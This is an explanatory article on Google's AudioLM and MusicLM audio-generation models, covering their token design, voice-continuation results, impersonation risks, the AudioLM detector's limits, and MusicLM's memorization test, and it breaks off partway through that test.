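# Google's AudioLM and MusicLM: voice continuation, music from text, and the decisions to withhold and release (2022–2023)

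## How AudioLM continues speech and piano music

AudioLM is an audio-generation model that Google researchers published in September 2022. It continues a few seconds of recorded speech with new words in the same voice, or a few seconds of piano with music that carries on the melody and rhythm. The researchers trained it on sound alone, without transcripts or sheet music (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, *AudioLM*, 2022). Google had no plans to release the model. A few months later, Google researchers reused its generation stages in MusicLM, which makes music from written descriptions.

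### Good sound or long structure

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that measure the sound wave at fixed intervals. AudioLM's speech recordings have 16,000 samples per second.

A language model also works along a list, made up of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary (for text, usually words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the list and repeats. Audio samples could in principle serve as the tokens, but their number makes this difficult. A written sentence takes a few dozen characters, while its waveform typically holds hundreds of thousands of values, as Borsos and Zeghidour noted in *AudioLM* (2022), Google's blog post on the model.

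WaveNet, a model from Google DeepMind, generated audio one sample at a time. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (*WaveNet*, 2016) trained it on 44 hours of speech from 109 people. Without text to read, it produced made-up words with realistic intonation and even the speakers' breathing. Each prediction drew on only about the last 300 milliseconds, or two to three speech sounds. When it generated music, the genre and instruments changed from one second to the next.

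The problem persisted after WaveNet. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, tried the sample-by-sample method again with a small Transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a thousand hours of audiobooks. The model produced babble in a voice that kept changing, and took half an hour to generate ten seconds of audio.

Compressing the audio first makes the list shorter. OpenAI's Jukebox did this for songs, which have about 10 million samples per four minutes at CD quality. Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) found in *Jukebox* that the system's music stayed coherent for about 24 seconds, the span its top-level model could process at once. Their compression also added distortion, which they heard as scratchy noise. Two years later, Borsos and colleagues still cited "significant artifacts" as a weakness of Jukebox.

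In *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) at Facebook grouped short slices of speech into 50 to 200 recurring units and trained a language model on the sequence of units. Their system, GSLM, produced recognizable words and locally acceptable syntax without any text. But the units left out most of what distinguishes one voice from another, and the network that turned them back into sound was trained on a dataset with only one reader, so GSLM continued every prompt in that reader's voice.

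### Two kinds of token

AudioLM combines the two approaches by using one set of tokens for what a person says or plays and another for how the recording sounds.

The semantic tokens come from w2v-BERT, a Google network for speech recognition. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (*w2v-BERT*, 2021) trained it on unlabelled speech by hiding stretches of a recording and setting two tasks at once. In the contrastive task, the network picks the true code for a hidden moment from a set that also includes codes from elsewhere in the same utterance. In the masked-prediction task, it predicts the hidden code from the surrounding context. Both tasks encourage the network to represent speech sounds and their usual order.

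Borsos and colleagues took the version with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and read the activity of one intermediate layer every 40 milliseconds. They sorted these readings into 1,024 numbered clusters. Each reading's cluster number serves as a semantic token, giving 25 tokens per second.

The acoustic tokens come from SoundStream, a neural codec. A codec compresses audio and rebuilds it, as MP3 does; in a neural codec, trained networks do both jobs. SoundStream's encoder turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into a vector, a list of numbers, and its decoder turns vectors back into sound. Between these steps, each vector must become one or more tokens. The obvious method is to store the number of the nearest entry in a codebook, a numbered table of typical vectors. In *SoundStream*, Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021) calculated how large that codebook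 would be at 6,000 bits per second, with 75 vectors per second. Each vector gets 80 bits, so the codebook would need 2^80 entries, too many for any computer to store.

Residual vector quantization avoids this problem. The codec finds a rough match for the vector in a first codebook of 1,024 entries. It subtracts that match, looks up the remainder, or residual, in a second codebook, and repeats the process with each further codebook. The decoder adds up the chosen entries. A length given as 3 metres, 40 centimetres and 7 millimetres works similarly, since each figure covers only what the previous ones left over. AudioLM's speech codec has 12 codebooks, with 12,288 entries in all, and produces 50 × 12 = 600 acoustic tokens per second. Tokens from the early codebooks determine the broad character of the sound, including the speaker and the room, and later ones add detail.

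Borsos and colleagues measured both kinds of token on two scales. One is the ABX error rate, which *Libri-Light* (Kahn, Rivière and colleagues, 2019) also uses. For example, given two recordings of "bit" and one of "bet", an error occurs when one "bit" is closer to the "bet" than to the other "bit". Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The other scale is ViSQOL, a program that compares rebuilt audio with the original. *ViSQOL v3* (Chinen, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes it as estimating the average score that human listeners would give, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

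| Tokens | Bits per second | ABX error, same speaker | ABX error, across speakers | ViSQOL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 250 | 6.7% | 7.6% | 1.1 |
| Semantic | 6,000 | 5.6% | 6.2% | 1.4 |
| Acoustic | 2,000 | 22.4% | 28.7% | 3.3 |
| Acoustic | 6,000 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 3.9 |

Semantic tokens distinguish speech sounds well but reconstruct the recording poorly, while acoustic tokens do the reverse. The rows at 6,000 bits per second show that semantic tokens do not sound poor merely because there are few of them. ViSQOL scores similarity to the original recording, so even a clear sentence gets a low score if it is in the wrong voice. A score of 1.1 therefore shows that the original sound was lost, but not whether the words can still be understood.

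Borsos and colleagues also trained a language model on acoustic tokens only, without semantic tokens, and gave it four seconds of speech. The continuation kept the voice and the recording conditions, but the content was often close to babbling, much as with WaveNet.

### The three stages

AudioLM generates its tokens in three stages, each with its own Transformer of 0.3 billion parameters. In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the semantic token at step $t$, and $y_t^q$ is the acoustic token from codebook $q$ at step $t$. Codebooks 1 to 4 are "coarse" and 5 to 12 are "fine".

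**Semantic stage.** The model predicts each semantic token from the earlier ones:

$$p(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

When AudioLM predicts the next semantic token, it uses the earlier semantic tokens and leaves out the acoustic ones, on the assumption that the sound of the voice would add almost nothing to the prediction.

**Coarse acoustic stage.** The model predicts the tokens of the first four codebooks, step by step and, within each step, from codebook 1 to codebook 4:

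$$p(y_t^q \mid z,\; y_{<t}^{\le 4},\; y_t^{<q}), \quad q \le 4$$

$z$ without an index stands for the whole semantic sequence, including the tokens for audio not yet generated. The words are therefore settled before this stage starts, and the stage adds the speaker's voice and the acoustics of the room. It does not yet involve the fine tokens.

**Fine acoustic stage.** The model fills in the other eight codebooks:

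$$p(y_t^q \mid y^{\le 4},\; y_{<t}^{>4},\; y_t^{<q}), \quad q > 4$$

This stage doesn't use the semantic tokens, because the coarse tokens already contain whatever it needs from them. Borsos and colleagues assume that fine detail depends only on the coarse sound nearby, so they cut the audio into three-second pieces and process each separately. The stage raises the bitrate from 2,000 to 6,000 bits per second and removes the compression noise that remained after the coarse stage.

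These omissions keep the sequences short. A standard Transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with the others, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. In training, the semantic stage took in up to 30 seconds of audio at a time (750 tokens), the coarse stage up to 10 seconds (2,250 tokens) and the fine stage up to 3 seconds (1,800 tokens). A single model handling all 18,750 tokens of a 30-second clip would process 25 times as many as the semantic stage and need roughly 625 times as much computation for attention.

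For speech, all the parts (the codec, w2v-BERT, the clustering and the three Transformers) were trained on the same 60,000 hours of English from 7,439 speakers in Libri-Light. Kahn and colleagues had assembled this collection from LibriVox, a library of audiobooks. They removed everyone who also appears in the development and test sets of LibriSpeech, a smaller collection that researchers use for evaluation. AudioLM's test prompts come from the LibriSpeech test set, so those voices were not in its training data.

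### From a three-second prompt to ten seconds of speech

Suppose the prompt is three seconds long and the continuation is to last seven.

| | Per second | 3-second prompt | 7-second continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio samples | 16,000 | 48,000 | 112,000 |
| Semantic tokens | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| Coarse acoustic tokens | 200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Fine acoustic tokens | 400 | 1,200 | 2,800 |

First, w2v-BERT and its clusters turn the prompt's 48,000 samples into 75 semantic tokens, and SoundStream turns the same samples into 1,800 acoustic tokens. Before the semantic and coarse stages, the researchers delete immediate repeats among the semantic tokens, so fewer than 75 may remain. They took this method from Lakhotia and colleagues, who give the example of 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 becoming 10 11 21 32 21. Removing repeats means that a drawn-out vowel takes up less of the model's limited context.

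The semantic stage takes the 75 tokens and generates another 175, one at a time. These determine the new sentence's words and much of its rhythm, but not the voice speaking it. The coarse stage then takes all 250 semantic tokens and the prompt's 600 coarse tokens, and generates 1,400 more coarse tokens. Its only information about the speaker's voice comes from the prompt's coarse tokens. The fine stage adds 2,800 tokens, and the SoundStream decoder turns the result into a waveform.

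The three stages draw a total of 4,375 tokens for the continuation, while a model that predicted the audio sample by sample would need 112,000 predictions. AudioLM draws each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can lead to different sentences, and the user can't control which one results.

### Which tokens carry the words and which carry the voice

The staged design depends on semantic tokens capturing the spoken content and acoustic tokens capturing the details of the sound. To test this, Borsos and colleagues took LibriSpeech test recordings of 4 to 10 seconds, 2.2 hours in total, and kept only the semantic tokens. The coarse and fine stages then generated the sound from those tokens, three times for each recording. A speech-recognition system transcribed the results, and the researchers compared the transcripts with the original text.

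The word error rate was 6.0%, compared with 2.5% on the original recordings and 2.6% on audio that had only gone through SoundStream. Using semantic tokens therefore added about 3.5 percentage points. GSLM's rate on the same recordings was 6.6%, although its task was easier because it produced only one voice in a clean setting. Borsos and colleagues conclude that the semantic tokens capture the content "fully", which is slightly too strong. Nearly all the words survived, but there were some errors, and proper nouns were the main source.

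Speech regenerated from semantic tokens mostly lost the original speaker's voice. The researchers tested this with a classifier trained to recognize 291 LibriSpeech speakers, including those in the test set. It named the right speaker for every recording that had gone through SoundStream, but for only 3.2% of the speech regenerated from semantic tokens. Guessing would give 0.3%, so the semantic tokens do retain a trace of the speaker. That trace may lie in the delivery, since rhythm and intonation changed only slightly from one regenerated version to the next. Volhejn got a similar result with another model in 2025. Keeping the semantic tokens fixed and regenerating the rest produced the same sentence in completely different voices.

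Next, the researchers prompted AudioLM with both kinds of token, taken from three seconds of each test recording. They generated three seven-second continuations of each prompt and ran the classifier on the continuations alone. The classifier identified the prompt's speaker in 92.6% of cases.

In effect, AudioLM copies a voice from three seconds of audio. The speakers were absent from its training data, so it could not have stored their voices beforehand. The semantic tokens hold almost no information about who is speaking, as the 3.2% shows, so the voice must come from the prompt's 600 coarse tokens. The model produced speech in words the person had not said, and a classifier trained on real recordings of that person identified the voice as theirs. The older systems could not do this. WaveNet could imitate its 109 speakers only because it had trained on labeled recordings of each, and GSLM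 had only one voice. AudioLM needs no label, transcript or extra training for a new speaker.

The 92.6% figure is not a pure measure of the voice, because AudioLM also reproduces echo and background noise from the prompt, and a classifier trained on a reader's recordings may rely partly on the reader's room and microphone. The classifier also had to choose among 291 known people, which is easier than deciding whether an unknown recording is genuine. Borsos and colleagues add that accent and dialect might drift for groups poorly represented in the training data. These caveats make little practical difference, since someone who wants to pass for another person also benefits from a matching room, and human listeners in a separate test could hardly tell the continuations from recordings.

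The content of the continued speech is less impressive than the copied voice. The researchers tested how much language the semantic stage had learned by comparing the probabilities it gave to pairs of similar recordings. When one recording was a real word and the other a made-up one, such as "brick" and "blick", it gave the real word a higher probability in 71.5% of pairs, or 83.7% when the word occurred in LibriSpeech. It gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones in 64.7% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. GSLM scored 57.1% on the sentence test, and two reference models trained on phonetic transcripts scored 63.7% and 66.8%. Although AudioLM got over a third of the sentence pairs wrong, it learned about as much grammar from raw sound as those two models did from transcripts.

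Other groups soon adopted language modelling on codec tokens. *Towards audio language modeling* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits AudioLM with introducing the method and lists ten later models that use it. One of them, Microsoft's VALL-E, also needs only a three-second recording of an unfamiliar speaker, but it reads out text chosen by the user. Some later designs no longer use two separate tokenizers. According to *SpectroStream* (2025), Mimi, a codec from the research group Kyutai, puts semantic information into the first level of its own residual codes.

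### Piano

The three stages are not specific to speech, and the piano version tests how far the split between structure and sound carries over to music. Borsos and colleagues retrained every component, including w2v-BERT, on 40,000 hours of piano recordings from an internal Google dataset. The recordings cover players from beginners to experts and material from scales to famous pieces. In music, the semantic tokens represent melody, harmony and rhythm, and the acoustic tokens represent timbre and recording conditions.

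The codec is the only part that differs. For piano, three codebooks of 16,384 entries each were enough for high reconstruction quality. Each entry takes 14 bits, so each vector takes 42 bits, about as many as the 40 bits of the four coarse codebooks for speech. The coarse stage can predict all three levels, so the piano version has no fine stage.

The prompts were four-second extracts from MAESTRO, a public collection of piano performances that the model had not trained on. For comparison, the researchers again trained a model on acoustic tokens alone. Ten raters listened to 15 pairs of 20-second continuations, with each model continuing the same prompt, and preferred the full AudioLM in 83.3% of pairs. According to Borsos and colleagues, the two models sounded equally clean, but only the full one maintained a consistent melody.

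The test was small, with only 15 prompts, and compared AudioLM only with a cut-down version of itself. It doesn't show how AudioLM ranks against Jukebox or Perceiver AR, an earlier model that had also generated piano music from SoundStream tokens. It does support AudioLM's design, because the semantic tokens, which came from a method Google had developed for speech recognition, improved the piano music too.

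## Impersonation risk, the AudioLM detector and the decision not to release

Borsos and colleagues also tested AudioLM's continuations on human listeners, because the speaker classifier's 92.6% success rate doesn't show whether a person would believe them.

### The listening test

Ten raters, all proficient in English, gave 1,000 ratings of 100 ten-second clips from the LibriSpeech test set. Half the clips were real recordings, and the other half were three seconds of a real recording followed by seven seconds generated by AudioLM. The raters knew that the first three seconds were always genuine and judged whether the rest was too. They were right 51.2% of the time. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well in about 23% of such tests (p = 0.23), so the result is no real evidence that the raters could hear a difference.

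The researchers also passed the real clips through SoundStream, at the same bitrate as AudioLM's output. The SoundStream decoder produces all of AudioLM's speech and leaves slight compression noise, so raters could otherwise have picked out the synthetic clips by that noise alone. The test therefore measures how convincing the generated speech is, but a fraudster's fake would have to pass among ordinary recordings, which don't have this noise.

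The test was also small. A thousand ratings leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the raters' true success rate could have been 53% or 54%. The clips came from audiobooks, whose readers follow a prepared text, and seven seconds leave little time for a sentence to become incoherent. The test didn't cover conversation or voices that the listener knows well. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of phone scams, similarly criticizes most listening tests for using short, scripted clips without context. The raters did know that some clips were fake, an advantage that a person answering the phone usually lacks.

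### Later evidence on human listeners

Later studies used more listeners and commercial voice-cloning tools. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a service from ElevenLabs. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener said yes for 83% of pairs with a real voice and its clone, but for only 11% of pairs with two similar-sounding strangers. In a second experiment, 300 people heard single clips and recognized 61% of the clones as AI-generated. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so AudioLM's short audiobook samples were probably hard for listeners to judge.

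Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged clones to be human almost as often as real voices (58% against 62%). Listeners had judged the same real recordings to be human 81% of the time in an experiment where the fakes were generic AI voices, which are easier to spot. Convincing clones thus made listeners doubt real speech. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played recordings from that study to 172 new listeners, who classified 54% correctly. The listeners' confidence was not a useful guide to whether they were right.

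The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online game. Its 138 speech generators included language models that predict codec tokens, as AudioLM does. Listeners caught 65.9% of the fakes from these models. They recognized 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. The game showed the hardest fakes more often, which lowers the scores, but it also revealed the right answer after every clip, which helps players learn.

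Practice may help a little. Players of the game scored 67% in their first five rounds, and those who played more than 15 rounds scored 71%, though people who were good at it may have played longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not help them tell AI voices from human ones. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording they thought were synthetic, and the listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech.

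These results are mostly a little better than the 51.2% for AudioLM, but none suggests that an ordinary listener can reliably recognize a cloned voice.

### The harms and Google's decision

Borsos and colleagues wrote that a copied voice could be misused to fool a system that identifies people by their speech, or to impersonate a particular person to other people. Besides the possible drift in accent and dialect, they expected AudioLM to reflect social biases in its training data. They listed help for people with speech impediments and for composers among the benefits.

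In Google's blog post of 6 October 2022, Borsos and colleagues described AudioLM as a research project and wrote that they had "no plans to release it more broadly at this time". They did not give a reason outright, but went straight on to the danger that people might take the synthetic speech for real. They then presented a detector as "a crucial first step" against misuse, and mentioned audio watermarking as a possible later one. (Google now watermarks the output of its Lyria music models.)

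Google withheld the trained model but published the method. The paper gives the size of each network, the training settings and the hardware used, which was 16 of Google's TPU v4 chips for each of the three stages. The Libri-Light speech data was also public.

### How the detector works

The detector is a convolutional network, which runs small filters across its input. It has the same design as the researchers' speaker classifier, which reads a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The researchers trained the detector on one-second pieces of audio to tell AudioLM's continuations from real speech. For a longer clip, it scores overlapping one-second windows and combines the results. On a test set with equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, it was right 98.6% of the time.

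As in the listening test, the researchers compressed the real speech with SoundStream. When they left it uncompressed, the network quickly reached 100% accuracy, because it only had to recognize the codec. Such a detector would also flag genuine speech compressed with the same codec. Many detectors are trained on real speech that has been passed through a neural codec and labeled "fake", and *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that this probably makes false alarms on genuine compressed speech more likely. Because Google compressed both the real and the generated speech, its network had to detect traces of the language model itself.

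Google does not seem to have published the detector. Borsos and colleagues wrote in the paper that they "provide" a model for detecting AudioLM's speech, but they did not announce its release there or in the blog post, or in a later post on AudioLM's successor. Other researchers could copy the design from the description, but training it would take a large supply of AudioLM's speech, and Google had released only samples.

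### How far the detector reduces the risk

Borsos and colleagues wrote that they "mitigate" the risks of AudioLM by training this classifier, but that overstates its effect on the risk in 2022. A bank or a newsroom could not run the detector, and there was hardly any AudioLM speech in circulation to detect. Google limited the risk mainly by not releasing the model. The detector would have mattered more if Google had released AudioLM, and its value would then have depended on how common fakes were among the clips it checked.

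Suppose a platform checks a million clips, of which one in 1,000 is synthetic, and the detector makes the same 1.4% error on both kinds. (Google published only the overall accuracy, so equal error rates are an assumption.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips | 986 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Real clips | 13,986 | 985,014 | 999,000 |
| All clips | 14,972 | 985,028 | 1,000,000 |

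The share of flagged clips that are really synthetic is

$$\frac{986}{986 + 13{,}986} \approx 6.6\%$$

About 14 out of 15 alarms are false, even though the detector is right 98.6% of the time. Real clips far outnumber fakes, so a small error rate on real clips produces most of the alarms. A platform that removed every flagged clip would mostly remove genuine speech.

The same table also supports using the detector as a first filter. It reduces a million clips to about 15,000 for a closer look and misses only 14 fakes. The detector is even more useful on clips that are already suspect. If half of them are synthetic, as might be true of disputed recordings, 98.6% of those it flags are fake. Human listeners would be little help in either case, since they did no better than guessing on AudioLM's speech.

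Google Research reported that the AudioLM classifier also recognized speech from SoundStorm, a model Google introduced in 2023, with 98.5% accuracy. This is encouraging because SoundStorm generates acoustic tokens in a different way from AudioLM. But the two models share a codec and use the same kind of semantic tokens, and an impersonator could choose a generator that uses neither.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

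Researchers usually measure detectors by their equal error rate. They adjust the alarm threshold until the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags real speech, and report that rate, which is 50% for random guessing.

In *CodecFake+*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment similar to the situation of Google's detector. They trained a detector on speech from one generator, MaskGCT, which had copied voices from one collection of recordings. The equal error rate was 0% on more speech of the same kind, 12.3% when MaskGCT worked from a different collection, and 23.9% on a test set with 17 generators, although MaskGCT had produced more than half of the fakes in that set. The detector had partly learned the characteristics of the recordings rather than those of the generator. Google's detector was trained only on audiobook recordings, so it could have the same weakness.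 Chen, Du and colleagues lowered the error rate across the 17 generators to 11.9% by training on real speech processed by a balanced mix of codecs.

Detectors can also do worse on newer generators. In *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained on older kinds of synthetic speech had an equal error rate of 0.12% on familiar material, 18.9% on the 17 codec-based generators and 32.1% on 40 further ones. The best detector in the study had rates of 3.0% on the 17 generators and 21.8% on the 40. The second set also contains longer clips, which may account for part of the difference between the two sets.

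The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their listening game was right 94.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on language models that predict codec tokens, its worst result for any type of generator, but still well above the human listeners' 65.9%. Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, likewise found that detectors have more trouble generalizing with the move to codec-based speech. By combining other features with ones taken from what is left of a recording after removing the voice, Xu cut the equal error rate on unfamiliar codecs by 60.9% compared with the best existing system.

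Detectors for music show a similar pattern. In *MUSEBENCH* (2026), several detectors scored above 95% on music from generators that were not in their training data. Some of those generators were trained on the same licensed music catalogues, which may have made the test easier. On an unfamiliar dataset, the best neural detector reached only 79.8%, while a hand-designed detector from the streaming service Deezer, which looks for traces that generators leave in the sound, reached 94.4%. In *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025), Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues tested detectors on songs from the music services Suno and Udio and found that a commercial detector was fragile after simple audio processing.

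### AudioLM's successors and the spread of voice cloning

SoundStorm replaced AudioLM's coarse and fine stages. It starts with all the acoustic tokens blank and fills in many at once, working from the coarsest codebook to the finest. Borsos and Tagliasacchi (2023) reported in *SoundStorm* that this was 100 times faster than AudioLM's method and kept the voice more consistent. Combined with SPEAR-TTS, another Google model, SoundStorm could produce a dialogue from a transcript and a short recording of each speaker.

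This made impersonation more practical, because a user of AudioLM could not choose the words. Borsos and Tagliasacchi again warned of impersonation and of attacks on voice identification. They argued that SoundStorm was unlikely to add to the risks of the earlier models, partly because the AudioLM classifier could still detect its output. Programmers outside Google have since published an open-source version, *soundstorm-pytorch*, on GitHub.

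Google later built generated speech into its products. Google DeepMind (2024) listed the voice assistant Gemini Live and YouTube's automatic dubbing among them, along with two new features that generate long conversations between several speakers. With Gemini 2.5, users could turn a text into a conversation between two voices, according to Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5*. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes the company's speech translation, which covers more than 70 languages and keeps the speaker's tone and rhythm.

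The broadcaster David Greene sued Google over one of these products, the research tool NotebookLM, alleging that the company had based the tool's male voice on his. Google replied that the voice came from a paid professional actor, as reported in MediaPost's *Google AI-Generated Audio Could Become New Ad Frontier*.

Voice copying soon became more available even though Google withheld AudioLM. In January 2023, three months after Google's blog post, Microsoft presented VALL-E, which could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Microsoft was also cautious, so when Chen, Du and colleagues collected test material for *CodecFake+*, they had to take VALL-E's speech from its demonstration page, as they did for most of the 17 generators. But MaskGCT was openly available, and Müller and Choong write that language models of this type now dominate open-source speech generation.

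By then, voice cloning was also on sale to the public. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs, which offered instant voice cloning from $5 a month.

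## MusicLM: music from text and the test for copied training data

In January 2023, Google researchers published MusicLM, a model that generates music from a written description, such as "a calming violin melody backed by a distorted guitar riff". In *MusicLM*, Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023) identified the danger as copied music rather than copied voices, so they tested how often the model reproduces passages from its training data.

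### Training without captions

A text-to-music model has to learn which sounds go with which words. The direct way to teach it is with recordings paired with descriptions, but few such pairs existed. Image generators had learned from enormous collections of captioned pictures, while two earlier systems for generating sound from text had less than 5,000 hours of captioned audio. Music is also harder to caption than a picture. A few words can't specify a melody or the timbre of several instruments, and a single caption for a whole clip doesn't show when anything happens in it.

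MusicLM gets around the shortage with MuLan, a model that Huang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) presented in *MuLan*. MuLan has two networks. One turns ten seconds of music into a list of 128 numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Each list is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and training moves the points of matching music and text together. For a batch of $B$ matching pairs, with music points $a_i$ and text points $t_i$, the networks learn to minimize

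$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log \frac{h(a_i,t_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\left[h(a_i,t_j)+h(a_j,t_i)\right]}, \qquad h(a,t)=e^{a\cdot t/\tau}$$

The value of $h$ is large when two points are close together, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it falls as they move apart. The sum is therefore small when each clip is close to its own text and far from the other texts in the batch. For the version that MusicLM uses, each batch held 6,144 pairs.

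MuLan also needs text, but the text can be of poor quality. Huang and colleagues took 44 million 30-second clips (about 370,000 hours) from internet music videos and paired them with titles, tags, descriptions, comments and the names of playlists, such as "Salsa for broken hearts". Most comments and descriptions had nothing to do with the sound, so a filter trained on 700 hand-labeled sentences cut them from about 71 per video to an average of 0.4.

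With MuLan finished and frozen, the researchers could train MusicLM on recordings alone:

1. MuLan's audio network processes a training recording in overlapping ten-second windows, and the results are averaged into one point.
2. Residual vector quantization, with 12 codebooks of 1,024 entries, turns that point into 12 MuLan tokens.
3. The semantic and acoustic stages, which work as in AudioLM, learn to predict the recording's own tokens with the 12 MuLan tokens as an extra input.
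4. When a user enters a description, MuLan's text network turns it into a point, and the same codebooks turn the point into 12 tokens.
5. These 12 tokens take the place of the ones from the audio, and the stages generate new music from them.

In AudioLM's notation, with $m$ for the MuLan tokens, the stages compute

$$p(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, m) \quad\text{and}\quad p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, z,\, m)$$

MusicLM computes $m$ from audio during training and from text during generation, so its stages never process text directly. This works because MuLan puts a description close to the music that fits it, so both produce similar tokens.

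The drawback is that MusicLM receives only 120 bits of information about the text, in twelve tokens of 10 bits each, however long the description is. It also inherits MuLan's weaknesses, including trouble with negations ("no drums") and with instructions about what should come first.

Agostinelli and colleagues trained the stages on five million clips totaling 280,000 hours of music, seven times as much as AudioLM's piano version used. They did not disclose where the recordings came from, and a lawsuit over Google's training data later cited the dataset's size. The clips average about 3.4 minutes, roughly the length of a song. Each stage has 430 million parameters, compared with AudioLM's 300 million.

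Later developers have needed the substitution less, partly because software can now write the captions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation*, describe training on paired text as the usual method. They had a language model label overlapping 30-second windows of each track with genre, key, tempo, instruments and other features. These labels also give timing, which a single caption lacks.

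### Hummed melodies and longer pieces

MusicLM can also take a melody that someone hums, sings or whistles. The researchers trained another network on different versions of the same songs, such as covers and instrumentals, and on recordings of people humming and singing. The network places clips with the same melody close together regardless of the instrument. MusicLM combines this network's tokens with the MuLan tokens, so it can play the given melody in the style the text describes. In one of Google's examples, which Fortune (2023) described, a hummed "Bella Ciao" became a guitar solo, a string quartet and a jazz piece with saxophone.

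The semantic stage was trained on 30 seconds of audio at a time. To make longer pieces, MusicLM keeps the last 15 seconds as a prompt, generates 15 more and repeats. The researchers made clips of up to five minutes this way, and could change the text description every 15 seconds to move from one style to another.

### How well the music matched the text

To test MusicLM, the researchers built MusicCaps, a dataset they released to the public. It has 5,521 ten-second clips of real music, with descriptions by ten professional musicians. Listeners read one of these descriptions, heard two clips and chose the one that fitted it better, ignoring sound quality. The clips came from MusicLM, MusicCaps or two earlier systems, Riffusion and Mubert. Riffusion is an image generator retrained on pictures of sound. Mubert matches the text to tags and uses them to combine sounds made by musicians. Clips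 from each source appeared in 600 comparisons.

| Source | Wins in 600 comparisons | MuLan similarity (higher is better) | Fréchet Audio Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 472 | – | – |
| MusicLM | 312 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| Riffusion | 158 | 0.34 | 13.4 |
| Mubert | 97 | 0.32 | 9.6 |

MusicLM won 52% of its comparisons overall and 27% of those against the real recordings. It tended to lose when the description named more than five instruments, gave an order of events or used a negation. (The 30.0% in *He Who Types the Prompt Calls the Tune*, a summary of the work, is MusicLM's share of all the wins.)

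Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the MuLan similarity score favors MusicLM, because MuLan both measures how well the music matches the text and guides MusicLM's output. Such scores are also a weak guide to listeners' opinions. For MuQ-MuLan, a later model of the same type, Wu, Wang and colleagues found rank correlations with listeners' judgments of only 0.11 to 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The listening test uses people's judgments directly and ranks the systems in the same order.

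Fréchet Audio Distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real audio. MusicLM's lead on this measure depends on which network supplies the statistics. The lead is clear with the network used in the table, but with another network, trained on speech, MusicLM and Mubert scored almost the same (0.44 and 0.45).

InsideHook reported that MusicLM could imitate singing but that its lyrics were nonsense. By September 2026, Lyria 3.5 was generating songs with lyrics, up to three minutes long, in Google's Gemini app, and other systems could play along with a musician in real time, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026).

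### The memorization test

Agostinelli and colleagues adapted their test from work on text models, where researchers give a model the start of a training document and see whether it completes the rest. They applied it to the semantic stage, which sets melody and rhythm:

1. They picked clips at random from the training data.
2. They gave the model each clip's own 12 MuLan tokens, followed by between 0 and 250 of its semantic tokens, or up to 10 seconds of music.
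3. The model generated the next 125 semantic tokens, or 5 seconds. It used greedy decoding, which means that it always took the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.
4. They compared these 125 tokens with the ones in the original clip.

An exact match required all 125 tokens to be the same. Different tokens can sound alike, so the researchers also measured approximate matches.

For each passage, they made a histogram, a count of how often each of the 1,024 possible tokens occurs. They then calculated the cheapest way of turning the generated passage's histogram into the original's by moving counts from one token to another. Moving a count between two similar tokens costs little, and moving it between very different ones costs more. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem:

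$$\text{cost}(g,h)=\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=g_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij}=h_j$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are the two histograms, $P_{ij}$ is the amount moved from token $i$ to token $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centers of those tokens' clusters. A cost below 0.85 counted as an approximate match. The researchers set this threshold by testing pairs of unrelated passages, fewer than 0.01% of which fell below it.

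A histogram doesn't record the order of tokens, so the matching cost between the sequences 7 7 9 12 and 12 7 9 7 is zero, although they could be different tunes.

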